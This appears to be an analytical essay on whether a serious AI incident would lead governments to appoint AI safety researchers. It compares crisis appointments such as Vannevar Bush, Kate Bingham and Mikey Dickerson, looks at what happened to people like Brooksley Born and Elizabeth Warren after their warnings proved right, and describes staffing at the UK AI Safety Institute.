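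For an AI safety researcher with no government experience, Dickerson's route is the most encouraging of the eleven. He earned trust by doing useful work during the crisis and received the permanent post ten months later. But he had also taken time off from Google to work on the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns, according to USENIX's *Mikey Dickerson*. He had built and run computer systems for Obama's reelection a year before the website failed, so people around the president had already seen him work under pressure.

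The vaccine programs of 2020 came closest to giving outsiders real authority. On May 15 President Trump announced two leaders for Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce a Covid-19 vaccine within months. Moncef Slaoui, an immunologist who had run research and later vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, became chief adviser. General Gustave Perna became chief operating officer. Perna had no background in medicine, but he led the Army command that supplies and maintains its equipment. The government thus had someone who had developed vaccines choose them, and a logistics specialist oversee the distribution of millions of doses.

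A day later the British government named Kate Bingham to chair its Vaccine Taskforce, which was to find and buy vaccines for the country. Bingham had invested in biotechnology companies for nearly 30 years, but has said her first reaction was to protest that she was no vaccine expert. That spring she had joined an expert group advising the government on vaccines. She was also married to a Treasury minister and had been at school with Prime Minister Boris Johnson's sister. Critics called the choice cronyism, while defenders said that few people in Britain knew as much about judging a drug company's chances. Her experience made her suitable for the job, but her connections may help explain why the government thought of her rather than another investor with a similar record.

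### The eleven appointments compared

The table shows the number of days from the start of each crisis to the public announcement, and the date of taking office for posts that required Senate confirmation. For Bush, the count starts on May 10, 1940, when Germany attacked France and the Low Countries. Counting from the outbreak of war in September 1939 would give 288 days. For the pandemic, the count starts on March 11, 2020, when the World Health Organization first called the outbreak a pandemic. Official biographies seldom mention security clearances, so "likely" means the clearance is inferred from the person's earlier jobs.

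| Person and crisis | Days to appointment | Earlier government work | Clearance beforehand | Tie to the person appointing | Field | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush, war in Europe | 36 | Navy research; chairman of federal aeronautics committee | Modern system did not yet exist | None; met Roosevelt through his uncle and Hopkins | Engineering and research management | Decision |
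| James Killian, Sputnik | 34 | Secret defense study; chairman of intelligence board | Yes | Known to Eisenhower from his Columbia years | University management | Advisory |
| Tom Ridge, September 11 | 9 | Congressman and governor | Unclear | Friend for 21 years | Law and politics | Decision, mainly coordination |
| Neel Kashkari, bank failures | 21 | Treasury since 2006 | Likely | Close aide to Paulson | Finance, earlier engineering | Decision |
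| Timothy Geithner, bank failures | 70; in office after 133 | Treasury for 13 years; head of New York Fed | Likely | Slight | Financial policy | Decision |
| Jeffrey Zients, HealthCare.gov | 21 | Chief performance officer; acting budget director | Likely | Adviser to Obama | Business management | Advisory on paper |
| Mikey Dickerson, HealthCare.gov | About 14 as contractor; 314 as official | None before the rescue | Unclear | Worked on the campaigns | Software reliability | Technical |
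| Moncef Slaoui, Covid-19 | 65 | Career in industry | Unclear | None known | Vaccine development | Technical |
| Gustave Perna, Covid-19 | 65 | Army general | Yes | Serving officer | Logistics | Decision, within the program |
| Kate Bingham, Covid-19 | 66 | Expert group on vaccines, briefly | Unclear | Married to a minister; knew Johnson's sister | Biotechnology investment | Technical |
| Chris Inglis, SolarWinds | 120; confirmed after 186 | Deputy director of the NSA | Yes | Former NSA colleague on Biden's staff | Intelligence and cybersecurity | Decision, mainly coordination |

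All six people who received decision posts already had a substantial record in public office, the military or an official body. Dickerson, Slaoui and Bingham had little or no such record, and all three received technical posts. The table's classification of Slaoui and Bingham is debatable. They could not sign contracts on their own authority, but the people who did relied heavily on their judgment, so some readers will think they held decision posts. Even on that reading, eight of the eleven had worked for government or on its official bodies for years before the crisis.

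Personal friendship is a poorer guide to who was appointed than the rival argument might suggest. It helped Ridge and Kashkari a good deal, but Bush, Geithner, Slaoui and Inglis had no close tie to the president who chose them. For three of those four, someone near the president knew their work. Hopkins and Delano helped Bush. Geithner had served at the Treasury under Robert Rubin and Lawrence Summers, who both advised Obama in 2008, and Inglis had a former colleague on the White House staff. A leader can apparently rely on someone else's trust in a candidate, which matters to researchers who will never meet a president but could easily work with someone who does.

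Four of the eleven had also helped design the office or program they went on to run. Bush wrote the plan for his committee, Killian took part in the meeting that proposed a science adviser, Kashkari worked on the bank rescue plan, and Inglis served on the commission that recommended a cyber director. This supports gabsherm's advice to prepare proposals early, and extends it from laws to jobs. But all four held official positions when they did this work, and nobody on the list got a post by sending in a proposal from outside government.

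Leaders announced nine of the eleven appointments within ten weeks, which leaves little time for a stranger to become known. Kashkari and Perna could start almost at once because they already worked for the government, and Zients was free until his next government job began in January.

### Did scientists need a seat on an official panel?

Killian's career suggests that outside scientists rise quickly only if they have already served on official panels. Bush also fits this pattern. He had done years of committee work, and the aeronautics committee gave him both a public post and a working example of what he wanted to build.

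The rule fails for the later cases. Slaoui and Dickerson did not rise through official panels, and Bingham had belonged to hers for only a few weeks. All three had done work in industry that the government urgently needed, and their results were easy to check. Several vaccines had reached the market during Slaoui's years at GlaxoSmithKline, and Dickerson had helped keep Google's websites running. AI safety researchers' results are harder to check, because success in their field often means that nothing bad happened, and an official can't tell whether their work was the reason. A researcher who had contained a misbehaving model in front of government engineers would have a record closer to Dickerson's.

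A seat on an advisory panel also does not guarantee influence. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which frightened Washington at least as much as Sputnik did. The scientists with the best official position sat on the General Advisory Committee to the Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. They unanimously advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. According to Rigden, President Truman asked them no questions and ordered the work to go ahead. In 1951 Truman created the Science Advisory Committee, which later met Eisenhower about Sputnik, but he never asked it for advice, and its members nearly resigned together.

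Rabi belonged to both groups, so his case is a useful test. In 1949 he had a panel seat during a national scare, but President Truman did not listen to scientists. Early in 1957 he had a panel seat and the president was a personal friend, but there was no scare. When he went to the White House about cuts to basic research, he received only sympathy. In October 1957 all three conditions were present, and within weeks the scientists had an office in the White House. Rigden plainly thinks that Truman was wrong, though Truman may have understood the scientists well enough and simply disagreed. Still, the comparison suggests that a crisis helps advisers the president already trusts more than it creates new trust. Truman had come to distrust Oppenheimer after a disastrous meeting in 1945, and the Soviet bomb did not change that.

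### Did leaders prefer managers to subject experts?

Some appointments seem to show a clear preference for managers. Ridge had no career in counterterrorism, and Zients did not build software. Killian is a less obvious example because people remember him as a scientist, but his degree was in business and engineering administration. During the Second World War he helped run MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which employed more than 4,000 people to develop radar. Eisenhower valued his ability to bring scientists together and get them to agree on an answer.

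Geithner, Inglis and Slaoui count against the idea, since each knew the subject of the crisis about as well as anyone available. But all three had also run large organizations or parts of them. The evidence therefore better fits the narrower claim that leaders usually wanted somebody with management experience and considered subject knowledge helpful but not essential. None of the eleven was working mainly as a researcher when appointed. Bush had done good work in electrical engineering, but by 1940 he was president of one institution and chairman of another.

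When leaders lacked one person with both qualities, they tended to appoint two. Perna organized deliveries while Slaoui judged the science, and Zients dealt with the White House and the contractors while Dickerson and his colleagues found the faults. After a serious AI incident, a general or a former executive could likewise lead the response publicly while a model evaluator ran the technical work. The expert in such a pair can be an equal, as Slaoui was to Perna. But the vaccine program had to make a product, and its success depended on biology that no official could change. If an AI incident led mainly to new rules or an investigation, officials would have less reason to give the expert equal standing.

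Few AI safety specialists have run anything as large as MIT or a drug company's vaccine division. The heads of research institutes and of safety teams at the large laboratories come closest. On this evidence, they would be more likely to be appointed than a more brilliant researcher who has never managed a budget.

### Limits of the comparison

Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, and their cases are not all independent. Three got their posts in the same pandemic, two in the same financial crisis and two in the rescue of the same website. A single unusual president can also account for much of the pattern, as the contrast between Truman and Eisenhower shows.

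The list is also biased toward cases like Bush, Killian and the vaccine programs, which are famous because they went well. In the same month that Bingham took over the Vaccine Taskforce, the British government gave its test-and-trace program to Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive and Conservative peer. Parliament's public accounts committee later severely criticized the results, and admirers of crisis appointments cite her much less often. More cases like hers would probably make insiders look less competent, but would not make them look less likely to be chosen.

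A more serious problem is that the table includes only people who were appointed. Hundreds of scientists sat on official panels in the 1950s, and nearly all of them stayed in their laboratories. To measure how much a panel seat helped, we would need to know how many plausible candidates had one and how many did not, but leaders rarely record whom they passed over. Cutler was unusual in saying outright that there was no second choice to Killian.

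These cases also lack a comparison with years without a crisis. Presidents mostly appoint people with government experience in those years too, so finding eight such people out of eleven does not show that crises favor insiders. A crisis might even improve an outsider's chances. The vaccine executive and the Google engineer probably would not have been offered comparable roles in an ordinary year, so both cases give some support to the view that a warning shot would open senior roles to AI safety specialists.

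The kind of crisis also affects who is given office. Vannevar Bush had five years and a very large budget during the war, so he had time to build an organization around scientists. In 2008 the Treasury had to act before the next bank failed, which favored people already in their jobs. Success with HealthCare.gov was judged by whether people could buy insurance on it, and engineers do well under such a clear test. A loss of control over an AI system might resemble any of these, depending on how quickly it spread and whether anybody could tell when it was over.

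Of the seven crises, the German advance of 1940 and Sputnik are closest to a warning shot, because they alarmed the American government before the country had suffered serious harm. In both cases, someone from the world of science gained a new office with direct access to the president, which supports the hopeful argument. But both times the president saw the threat as a foreign rival's military power, which American leaders already took seriously, and the remedy was to build more technology faster. Bush and Killian were offering to help with that, whereas many AI safety specialists would be asking a president to slow down.

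## What became of people who had given warning

Most of the people whom leaders appointed in past crises had not publicly predicted those crises. AI safety specialists would have predicted an AI crisis, and one would expect this to count in their favor, because a government that had ignored them could correct its mistake by hiring them.

As a rough test, the table lists seven people who gave specific warnings before well-known disasters. It shows the public posts each held in the five years after the disaster, when a government could have rewarded them for being right.

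| Person | Warning | Disaster | Public posts in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly, engineer at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol | July 1985, to the company's head of engineering: a failed seal could destroy a space shuttle | Challenger, January 1986 | None |
| Brooksley Born, head of a federal derivatives regulator | 1998, to fellow regulators and Congress: nobody was watching a huge and risky market | Financial crisis, September 2008 | Member of the official inquiry |
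| Richard Clarke, White House counterterrorism coordinator | January 2001, to the national security adviser: al-Qaeda needed urgent cabinet-level attention | September 11, 2001 | Presidential adviser on cybersecurity until early 2003 |
| Ivor van Heerden, hurricane researcher at Louisiana State University (LSU) | By 2004, to emergency planners: a hurricane could flood New Orleans | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | Head of the state's levee investigation |
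| Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund | August 2005, to central bankers: bankers had reasons to take hidden risks | Financial crisis, September 2008 | Adviser to India's prime minister; chief economic adviser; central bank governor |
| Elizabeth Warren, Harvard law professor | 2005 and 2007, to members of Congress and in a policy journal: home loans had become dangerous | Financial crisis, September 2008 | Chair of the bailout oversight panel; adviser setting up a consumer agency; senator |
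| Rick Bright, head of the federal agency that develops emergency vaccines and drugs | January 2020, to superiors in the health department: the country was not preparing for the coronavirus | Covid-19, March 2020 | A lesser research post; member of Joe Biden's transition advisory board |

Rajan is the only one whom a government appointed to a decision-making post in that time. Warren was elected to the Senate after the president passed her over for the job she wanted.

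### Two warnings about finance

Born ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small agency that oversees derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat). By 1997 the market in privately negotiated derivatives had reached an estimated $28 trillion, and nobody had to report their positions to a regulator. Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* (2009) recounts that Born proposed to begin by asking how the market worked. On April 21, 1998, the other financial regulators tried to talk her out of it. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes handwritten notes of an April meeting at which Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified". Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, feared that trading would move to London. Born published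 her questions anyway on May 7, and Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, condemned them the same day.

Born soon had something close to a warning shot. In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous bets on derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to organize a $3.6 billion private rescue. The following month Congress barred her agency from acting on these derivatives for six months. When President Clinton's aides asked about a second term, she told them she wasn't interested, and left in June 1999.

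After the crash of 2008, President Obama gave Born's old job to Gary Gensler. The American Prospect reports that Gensler had worked at the Clinton Treasury on the 2000 law that kept most of these derivatives unregulated. He later wrote to a senator that the regulatory structure had "failed the American people", and the Senate confirmed him by 88 votes to 6, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Gensler wins Senate's confirmation as new CFTC chairman* (2009). Born received a seat on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and a Profile in Courage Award.

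Being right may not have counted against Born, since she was 68, had retired from her law firm in 2003, and does not seem to have sought the job. The case is clearer evidence that having been wrong did Gensler little harm. He went on to regulate derivatives strictly, so Born's warning did shape policy, though someone else was in charge.

Rajan fared much better after the same crisis. He presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) in August 2005 at the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that economies might be more exposed to financial-sector turmoil than before, and he thought the managers of financial firms had incentives to take too much risk. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise "slightly Luddite", a remark mentioned in Walker's interview with Rajan, *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy,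 and Unintended Consequences*.

In November 2008 India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, made Rajan an honorary adviser. Singh's government appointed him chief economic adviser in August 2012 and named him governor of the central bank a year later. His prediction was part of his reputation by then. The Hindu's *Raghuram Rajan takes over as Chief Economic Advisor* describes him as one of the very few who had foreseen the crisis. But Business Standard's *Meet Raghuram Rajan, the new RBI chief* attributes his promotion to his international experience and his ability to bridge differences between the central bank and the finance ministry, where he had just spent a year. He had also chaired an Indian government committee on financial reform before Lehman Brothers failed. The warning probably helped him most by making him famous. And nobody in Delhi had to admit a mistake to appoint him, since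 the people he had contradicted were mostly American.

### Warnings from inside an organization

Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that a failure of the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the night before the Challenger launch, he and other Thiokol engineers argued by telephone that it was too cold to fly, and their managers overruled them. After he testified to the presidential commission on the accident, colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave within months and spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

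Allan McDonald, a more senior Thiokol manager, had also opposed the launch and refused to sign the approval. Thiokol demoted him after he testified, but members of Congress objected, and the company, which depended on federal contracts, put him in charge of redesigning the faulty joint. The two men had given much the same warning, but McDonald had managed the booster program and had defenders in Congress.

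Van Heerden got into trouble more for what he said after Katrina than for his forecast. His group at LSU had modeled how a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and a federal planning exercise used its work in 2004. After Katrina he led the state's investigation, Team Louisiana, and blamed the flooding on flaws in levees built by the Army Corps of Engineers. The Lens' *Too late to save face but time for LSU to settle* (2013) reports that the university tried to remove him as the team's leader and that the governor insisted on his return. In 2009 LSU took away his title as deputy director of its hurricane center and told him his job would end the next year. He sued, claiming that officials feared losing federal grants, and settled in 2013 for $435,000, of which LSU paid $50,000, according to LSU Reveille.

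It is harder to say how the warning affected Bright's career. Public Citizen's *What the Bright Complaint Reveals about the Trump Administration's COVID-19 Response* describes his claim that he was pressing the health department for resources by January 10, 2020, and that eight days later he asked his superior, Robert Kadlec, to arrange senior meetings. Kadlec allegedly replied that he was not sure this was "a time sensitive urgency". In April the department moved Bright to a post at the National Institutes of Health in which he supervised nobody. He called this retaliation, but Michigan Public (2020) notes that at the time he blamed his removal on a different dispute, over his refusal to fund drugs and vaccines without scientific merit. The department settled with him in August 2021.

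Clarke had the best access of the seven. Five days after President George W. Bush took office, he asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, for an urgent cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda. The meeting took place on September 4, 2001, a week before the attacks. Bush then gave the new homeland security office to Tom Ridge and made Clarke an adviser on cybersecurity, a move Clarke had requested before the attacks. Clarke left government in early 2003 and criticized the administration in a bestselling book and before the 9/11 Commission. He could say that he had warned everyone, but critics could reply that he was in charge of coordinating counterterrorism when the attacks happened. AI safety researchers inside a government institute would be open to the same criticism.

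### Elizabeth Warren and the consumer bureau

Of the seven careers, Warren's comes closest to fitting the hopeful argument. She saw the danger and proposed an agency to deal with it, and Congress created one after the crash.

Early in 2005 Elizabeth Warren spoke to about 40 members of the House of Representatives at a dinner. The host, Rosa DeLauro, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Elizabeth Warren, touted to lead new consumer protection agency, has powerful enemies* that Warren told them housing "is going to crash". Two years later, in *Unsafe at Any Rate*, Warren called for a commission to screen loans and credit cards for safety, as an existing one did for household goods. She argued that no American could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could take out a mortgage with the same chance of putting them on the street. Companies with no federal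 supervision had issued 52 percent of risky "subprime" mortgages in 2005, and the agencies that did supervise lenders focused mainly on keeping banks sound.

The crash gave Elizabeth Warren a platform when Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, put her on the panel overseeing the bank rescue. She then became the panel's chair. Pulse Uganda's *Elizabeth Warren Lost Her Dream Job but Gained a Path to 2020*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how she used the panel's report to recommend a new regulator and won over two of Obama's closest advisers, David Axelrod and Valerie Jarrett. Obama signed the law creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. A single director would run it instead of a committee, which made it stronger in some ways than what she had proposed but also gave opponents more reason to care who the director was.

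Ending a filibuster in the Senate took 60 votes, and in the summer of 2010 the Democrats had 59. Chris Dodd, the Democrat who chaired the banking committee, called Warren "a terrific nominee" but saw a "serious question" about the votes, according to Roll Call's *Geithner* (2010). The White House considered making her interim director, or appointing her while the Senate was in recess, which requires no vote. *The Elizabeth Warren end run* (Benner, 2010) reports that both ideas failed that September when Dodd and two moderate Republicans, Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins, opposed them. Obama instead made Warren an assistant to himself and an adviser to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, to build the bureau. She spent a year hiring its staff, with no promise that she would lead it.

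By the time Warren finished, the Democrats had lost seats and held 53 in the Senate. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would block any director until Congress replaced the post with a board, took control of the bureau's budget and gave bank regulators a check on its rules. UPI (2011) reported that only two Republicans had not signed, so the Democrats would have had 55 votes even with both of them. The Republicans objected to the powers of the post, and they raised the same objection when Obama nominated Richard Cordray in July. Cordray was a former attorney general of Ohio whom Warren had recruited to the bureau.

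Warren also had opponents inside the administration. As head of the oversight panel, she had publicly questioned Geithner about where the rescue money went. Naked Capitalism's *Elizabeth Warren in Treasury Crosshairs Again* (2010) describes a July 2010 Huffington Post report that he opposed her nomination, which the Treasury disputed. Geithner told an interviewer that she was "absolutely" qualified but would not say she was his first choice. According to the Times article, he and Summers, by then Obama's chief economic adviser, described her in White House meetings as unreasonable. Geithner later wrote in his memoir, quoted by the Associated Press (2015), that she was "better at impugning our choices" than at finding feasible alternatives. The Nation's *Why Is Obama Dragging His Heels on Appointing Elizabeth Warren* argued, while the decision was still open, that these men were a bigger problem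 for her than the Republicans.

The Republican blockade explains why nobody could win confirmation in 2011, but not why Obama preferred Cordray to Warren. The Times reports that he thought Cordray had a better chance in the Senate. Yet the same senators blocked Cordray for two years, and in January 2012 Obama appointed him without their consent, which he could in principle have done for Warren. This suggests that her enemies in the Treasury and the banking industry influenced the choice, though Obama may have expected the Republicans to relent for a less famous nominee. Critics had also complained that Warren had no management experience, and her year of successfully building the bureau apparently did not change enough minds.

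Jarrett telephoned Warren with the decision and suggested she run for the Senate. In November 2012 Warren defeated Scott Brown, one of the two Republicans who had not signed the letter. Two years later she opposed the investment banker Obama had chosen for the third-ranking job at the Treasury, and he withdrew. She told the Times that she would have stayed "and done it forever" if Obama had made her director.

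### Clarke and Eddy's "Warnings"

In 2017 Clarke published *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* with R.P. Eddy, another former White House official. (In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee disasters but no one believed her.) The book covers seven past warnings, including van Heerden's, and then people warning about future dangers, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI. According to Big Think, Clarke and Eddy hold that four things decide whether a warning is heeded: the qualities of the person who gives it, the response of the people in power, the nature of the predicted event and the behavior of the critics. In a talk covered by MIT News, Clarke added that decision makers want to know which other experts agree, and that they discount anything that has never happened before. A severe AI incident would remove the obstacle of having no precedent, but a lack of agreement among experts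 might remain.

Clarke and Eddy mainly ask why leaders ignore warnings, not what happens to the people who were right. But even people who want governments to heed warnings tend to imagine the experts as advisers. Clarke, in *Cultivating Cassandras*, proposes a small group drawn from every cabinet agency to spot important warnings, so the new jobs would go to officials who listen to experts. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), written by the person who led the US cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly council of technical leaders from the AI laboratories and senior security officials, with a single White House official responsible for acting on its findings.

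Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) criticizes Clarke and Eddy for never making clear in their book how they selected the warnings worth taking seriously. Mal Warwick on Books objects that their Cassandras were far from ignored, although some spent decades trying to be heard. The table has a similar selection problem. Its seven people are well known partly because their stories are about injustice, and an expert who warned quietly and then got a promotion would be much harder to find.

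The only systematic evidence is about a related group, corporate whistleblowers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their duties. But these people accused their employers of crimes, which is more hostile than predicting an accident. Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of people who predicted public disasters, including those who were wrong, to see who later held office.

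### Why being right seldom leads to office

Hiring someone who gave a warning draws attention to the people who dismissed it, and they may still be in power. A change of government reduces this problem only if the new leaders bring in new people. Obama came from a different party than the president in office when the banks failed, but he took much of his economic team from the Clinton Treasury that had stopped Born. The team included Summers, who had telephoned her in 1998 to complain.

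People who keep repeating an unwelcome message also lose goodwill. Rubin recalled Born's approach as "strident", and Levitt said others had called her abrasive. Her supporters thought this was an excuse, and some suspected sexism. A colleague quoted in The Nation's *The Woman Greenspan, Rubin & Summers Silenced* gave a simpler explanation: she did not play tennis or have lunch with the men who made the decisions. Levitt came to regret the distance, saying in Stanford Law School's *Lessons Not Learned*, "I wish I knew her better in Washington." This supports the rival argument, since Levitt thought that knowing Born personally would have changed how he treated her evidence.

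Leaders can also reasonably doubt that someone who understood a danger knows what to do about it. Geithner had a similar complaint about Warren. He conceded that she worried about the right things, but he had to keep banks open that week. The doubt is stronger for researchers who have never run an organization, although inexperience can't explain what happened to Born, Clarke or Bright, who had all run one or held senior office.

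When people have given warning and been proved right, putting them on an inquiry is a convenient way to acknowledge this and use their knowledge without giving them authority over anyone. Born, van Heerden and Warren all received such posts. But an inquiry can finish too late to affect the law. Born's commission reported in January 2011, six months after Obama signed the main financial reform. Investigating a disaster also means finding fault with powerful people, and van Heerden and Warren made some of their worst enemies this way. An AI safety specialist who joined an inquiry in the hope of a better post afterward would risk making the same kind of enemies.

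### People who warned and then reached office

Winston Churchill is the strongest counterexample. He had been out of office since 1929 and spent much of the 1930s telling Parliament that Germany was rearming faster than Britain. On the day Britain declared war, Neville Chamberlain, whose policy Churchill had attacked for years, brought him back to run the navy. Chamberlain did so despite the embarrassment because Churchill had a following in Parliament and would have been more dangerous outside the government. Eight months later Churchill was prime minister. He had been right about Germany, but he was also an insider who had run the navy a quarter of a century earlier and held several other cabinet jobs.

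General Eric Shinseki returned to government after a change of administration. As the US Army's chief of staff, he told a Senate committee in February 2003 that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders publicly dismissed the figure, and he retired that June. In December 2008 President-elect Obama chose him as secretary of veterans affairs and said Shinseki had been right about the war. The job was a cabinet post but gave him no authority over troop deployments. As a retired four-star general, he would have been a plausible candidate even without a correct prediction.

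Bright's return was more modest. BioSpace's *Bright Settles Dismissal Complaint While Whistleblower Case Continues* reports that Biden put him on the transition's Covid-19 advisory board in November 2020, days after the election. The board lasted until the inauguration, and Bright did not return to running his old agency.

In all three cases, and in Rajan's, either the person making the appointment had not rejected the warning, or the person who gave it had enough political support to be hard to exclude. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned publicly about AI in April 2023 and was leading the British government's AI taskforce two months later. He had the further advantage that no disaster had yet embarrassed anyone in government.

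## AI safety researchers in government, 2023 to 2025

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 alarmed several governments, although no disaster had happened. They had months to choose people, whereas a real emergency might allow only days. If safety specialists had struggled to get appointed under these favorable conditions, it would be hard to expect a warning shot to open many senior roles to them.

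AI safety researchers did fairly well at getting government roles in Britain and less well in the United States. Each country set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 and hired people whose main work was preventing severe harm from AI. In Britain these researchers directed much of the technical work, and one of them later advised the prime minister. The American institute appointed one prominent alignment researcher to its leadership, which some agency staff reportedly tried to stop.

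### Ian Hogarth and the Frontier AI Taskforce

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times that the corporate race toward "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy the human race. According to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he had invested in more than 50 AI companies. The same month, the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and in June it made Hogarth the chair. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November.

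Hogarth was mainly an investor, not an AI safety specialist. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers praised his commercial experience and industry connections, but did not mention his essay or present him as someone who had given warning. The essay evidently did not hurt his standing with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a Downing Street meeting in May 2023 at which Sunak surprised the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by raising the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Hogarth's concerns were hardly fringe when the companies themselves were expressing them.

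Hogarth was new to government, but some of the people designing his job came from his professional circle. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, another London technology investor, helped design the Taskforce that spring. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the technology secretary's adviser on AI, had been a research assistant on the annual AI report that Hogarth co-wrote. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, led the work of setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He came from politics, and Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* reports that he had advised Michael Gove at the education department and run the digital side of the campaign to leave the European Union.

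These connections make a personal recommendation likely but do not prove one. Hogarth told a House of Lords committee that being asked was daunting, but did not say who had asked him. The appointment also had a recent precedent, because the government based the Taskforce on the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce, which another investor, Kate Bingham, had chaired. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* urged ministers to have the new body report directly to the prime minister, and Hogarth reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary.

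### What Hogarth gave up

Hogarth owned shares in companies whose models his team would test. He and Sarah Munby, the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, went through all his investments, as he explained in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The department published the results in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Four holdings fell directly within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three and arranged not to profit personally from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that the department considered out of scope.

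The department priced these sales at the shares' June 2023 value so that he would not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He kept his job at Plural, the investment firm he co-founded, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

The post was unpaid, and Hogarth told the Lords there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to take it. The sale turned out to be very costly. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Safety researchers at the big laboratories often hold shares in their employers too, and most have less other wealth than Hogarth had.

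The criticism continued after the shares were sold. In October 2023, Byline Times asked in *Outside the system* (2023) what interests the other people on the Taskforce had and whether public money was flowing to private benefit. The article also dwelt on their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to help others as much as possible and has funded a good deal of AI safety research. The movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then on trial for fraud.

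### The researchers who advised or joined

When Hogarth arrived, the department's only researcher with experience of the most advanced AI was Rajkumar, who had put his doctorate on hold. By September Hogarth had hired about ten more. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said they included people from DeepMind and three safety organizations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The taskforce also took on outside partners, including ARC Evals (now METR). Safety researchers could therefore help the British government in 2023 as staff, partners or board members.

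The first advisory board had seven members. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and three were senior national security officials, including the director of GCHQ. The board gave researchers with no government background regular contact with people ministers already trusted.

Career officials ran the Taskforce day to day. Sunak released one of his senior aides, Ollie Ilott, to be its director. Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Even the head of safety, Nate Burnikell, was a civil servant who had worked on Covid and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. As in the vaccine programs, the government paired outside experts with people who knew how to get things done in government.

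Some early recruits soon left. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who had helped plan the research program, returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had also stepped back by February 2024. Rajkumar left the civil service that August (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024).

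Geoffrey Irving stayed at the AI Safety Institute and was its chief scientist by January 2025. In *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), Hogarth recalls a potential recruit telling him and Rajkumar in July 2023 that they might get some good people but probably never someone like Irving. Seven months later, they announced that Irving was joining from DeepMind as a research director. Irving thought senior safety researchers were scarcest in technical work close to policy, and all but one of the many people he consulted advised him to choose the institute over a laboratory. He spends most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system will not cause severe harm. His post is technical but gives him some access to diplomacy, and he has traveled to an AI summit in Seoul with the British delegation.

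The team grew to 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. This was quick for a government, but Hogarth had hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. He told the Lords that private employers were offering his candidates ten times as much. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the institute, describes other obstacles to recruiting in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Security checks could keep out experts who had not lived in Britain for long, and recruiting without seeing candidates' names made it harder to spot people with rare skills. In response, the institute tried a faster approval process.

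Dido Harding, the former head of test-and-trace, was one of the peers who questioned Hogarth. She told him she had been in a similar position and thought he was building a team from a single discipline when he needed several. Hogarth replied that he was bringing AI researchers together with national security officials first, and that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to achieve nothing. This focus helped safety specialists, whose subject came first, and disadvantaged people who worked on AI and fairness or on everyday uses of AI.

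### Jade Leung's move to Downing Street

Leung had a doctorate in AI governance and worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, before spending two years at OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She took a large pay cut to join the British institute in October 2023, as TIME's *Jade Leung* reports, and was its chief technology officer by May 2024. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, who had replaced Sunak as prime minister a year earlier, made her his AI adviser. She split her week between Downing Street and the institute.

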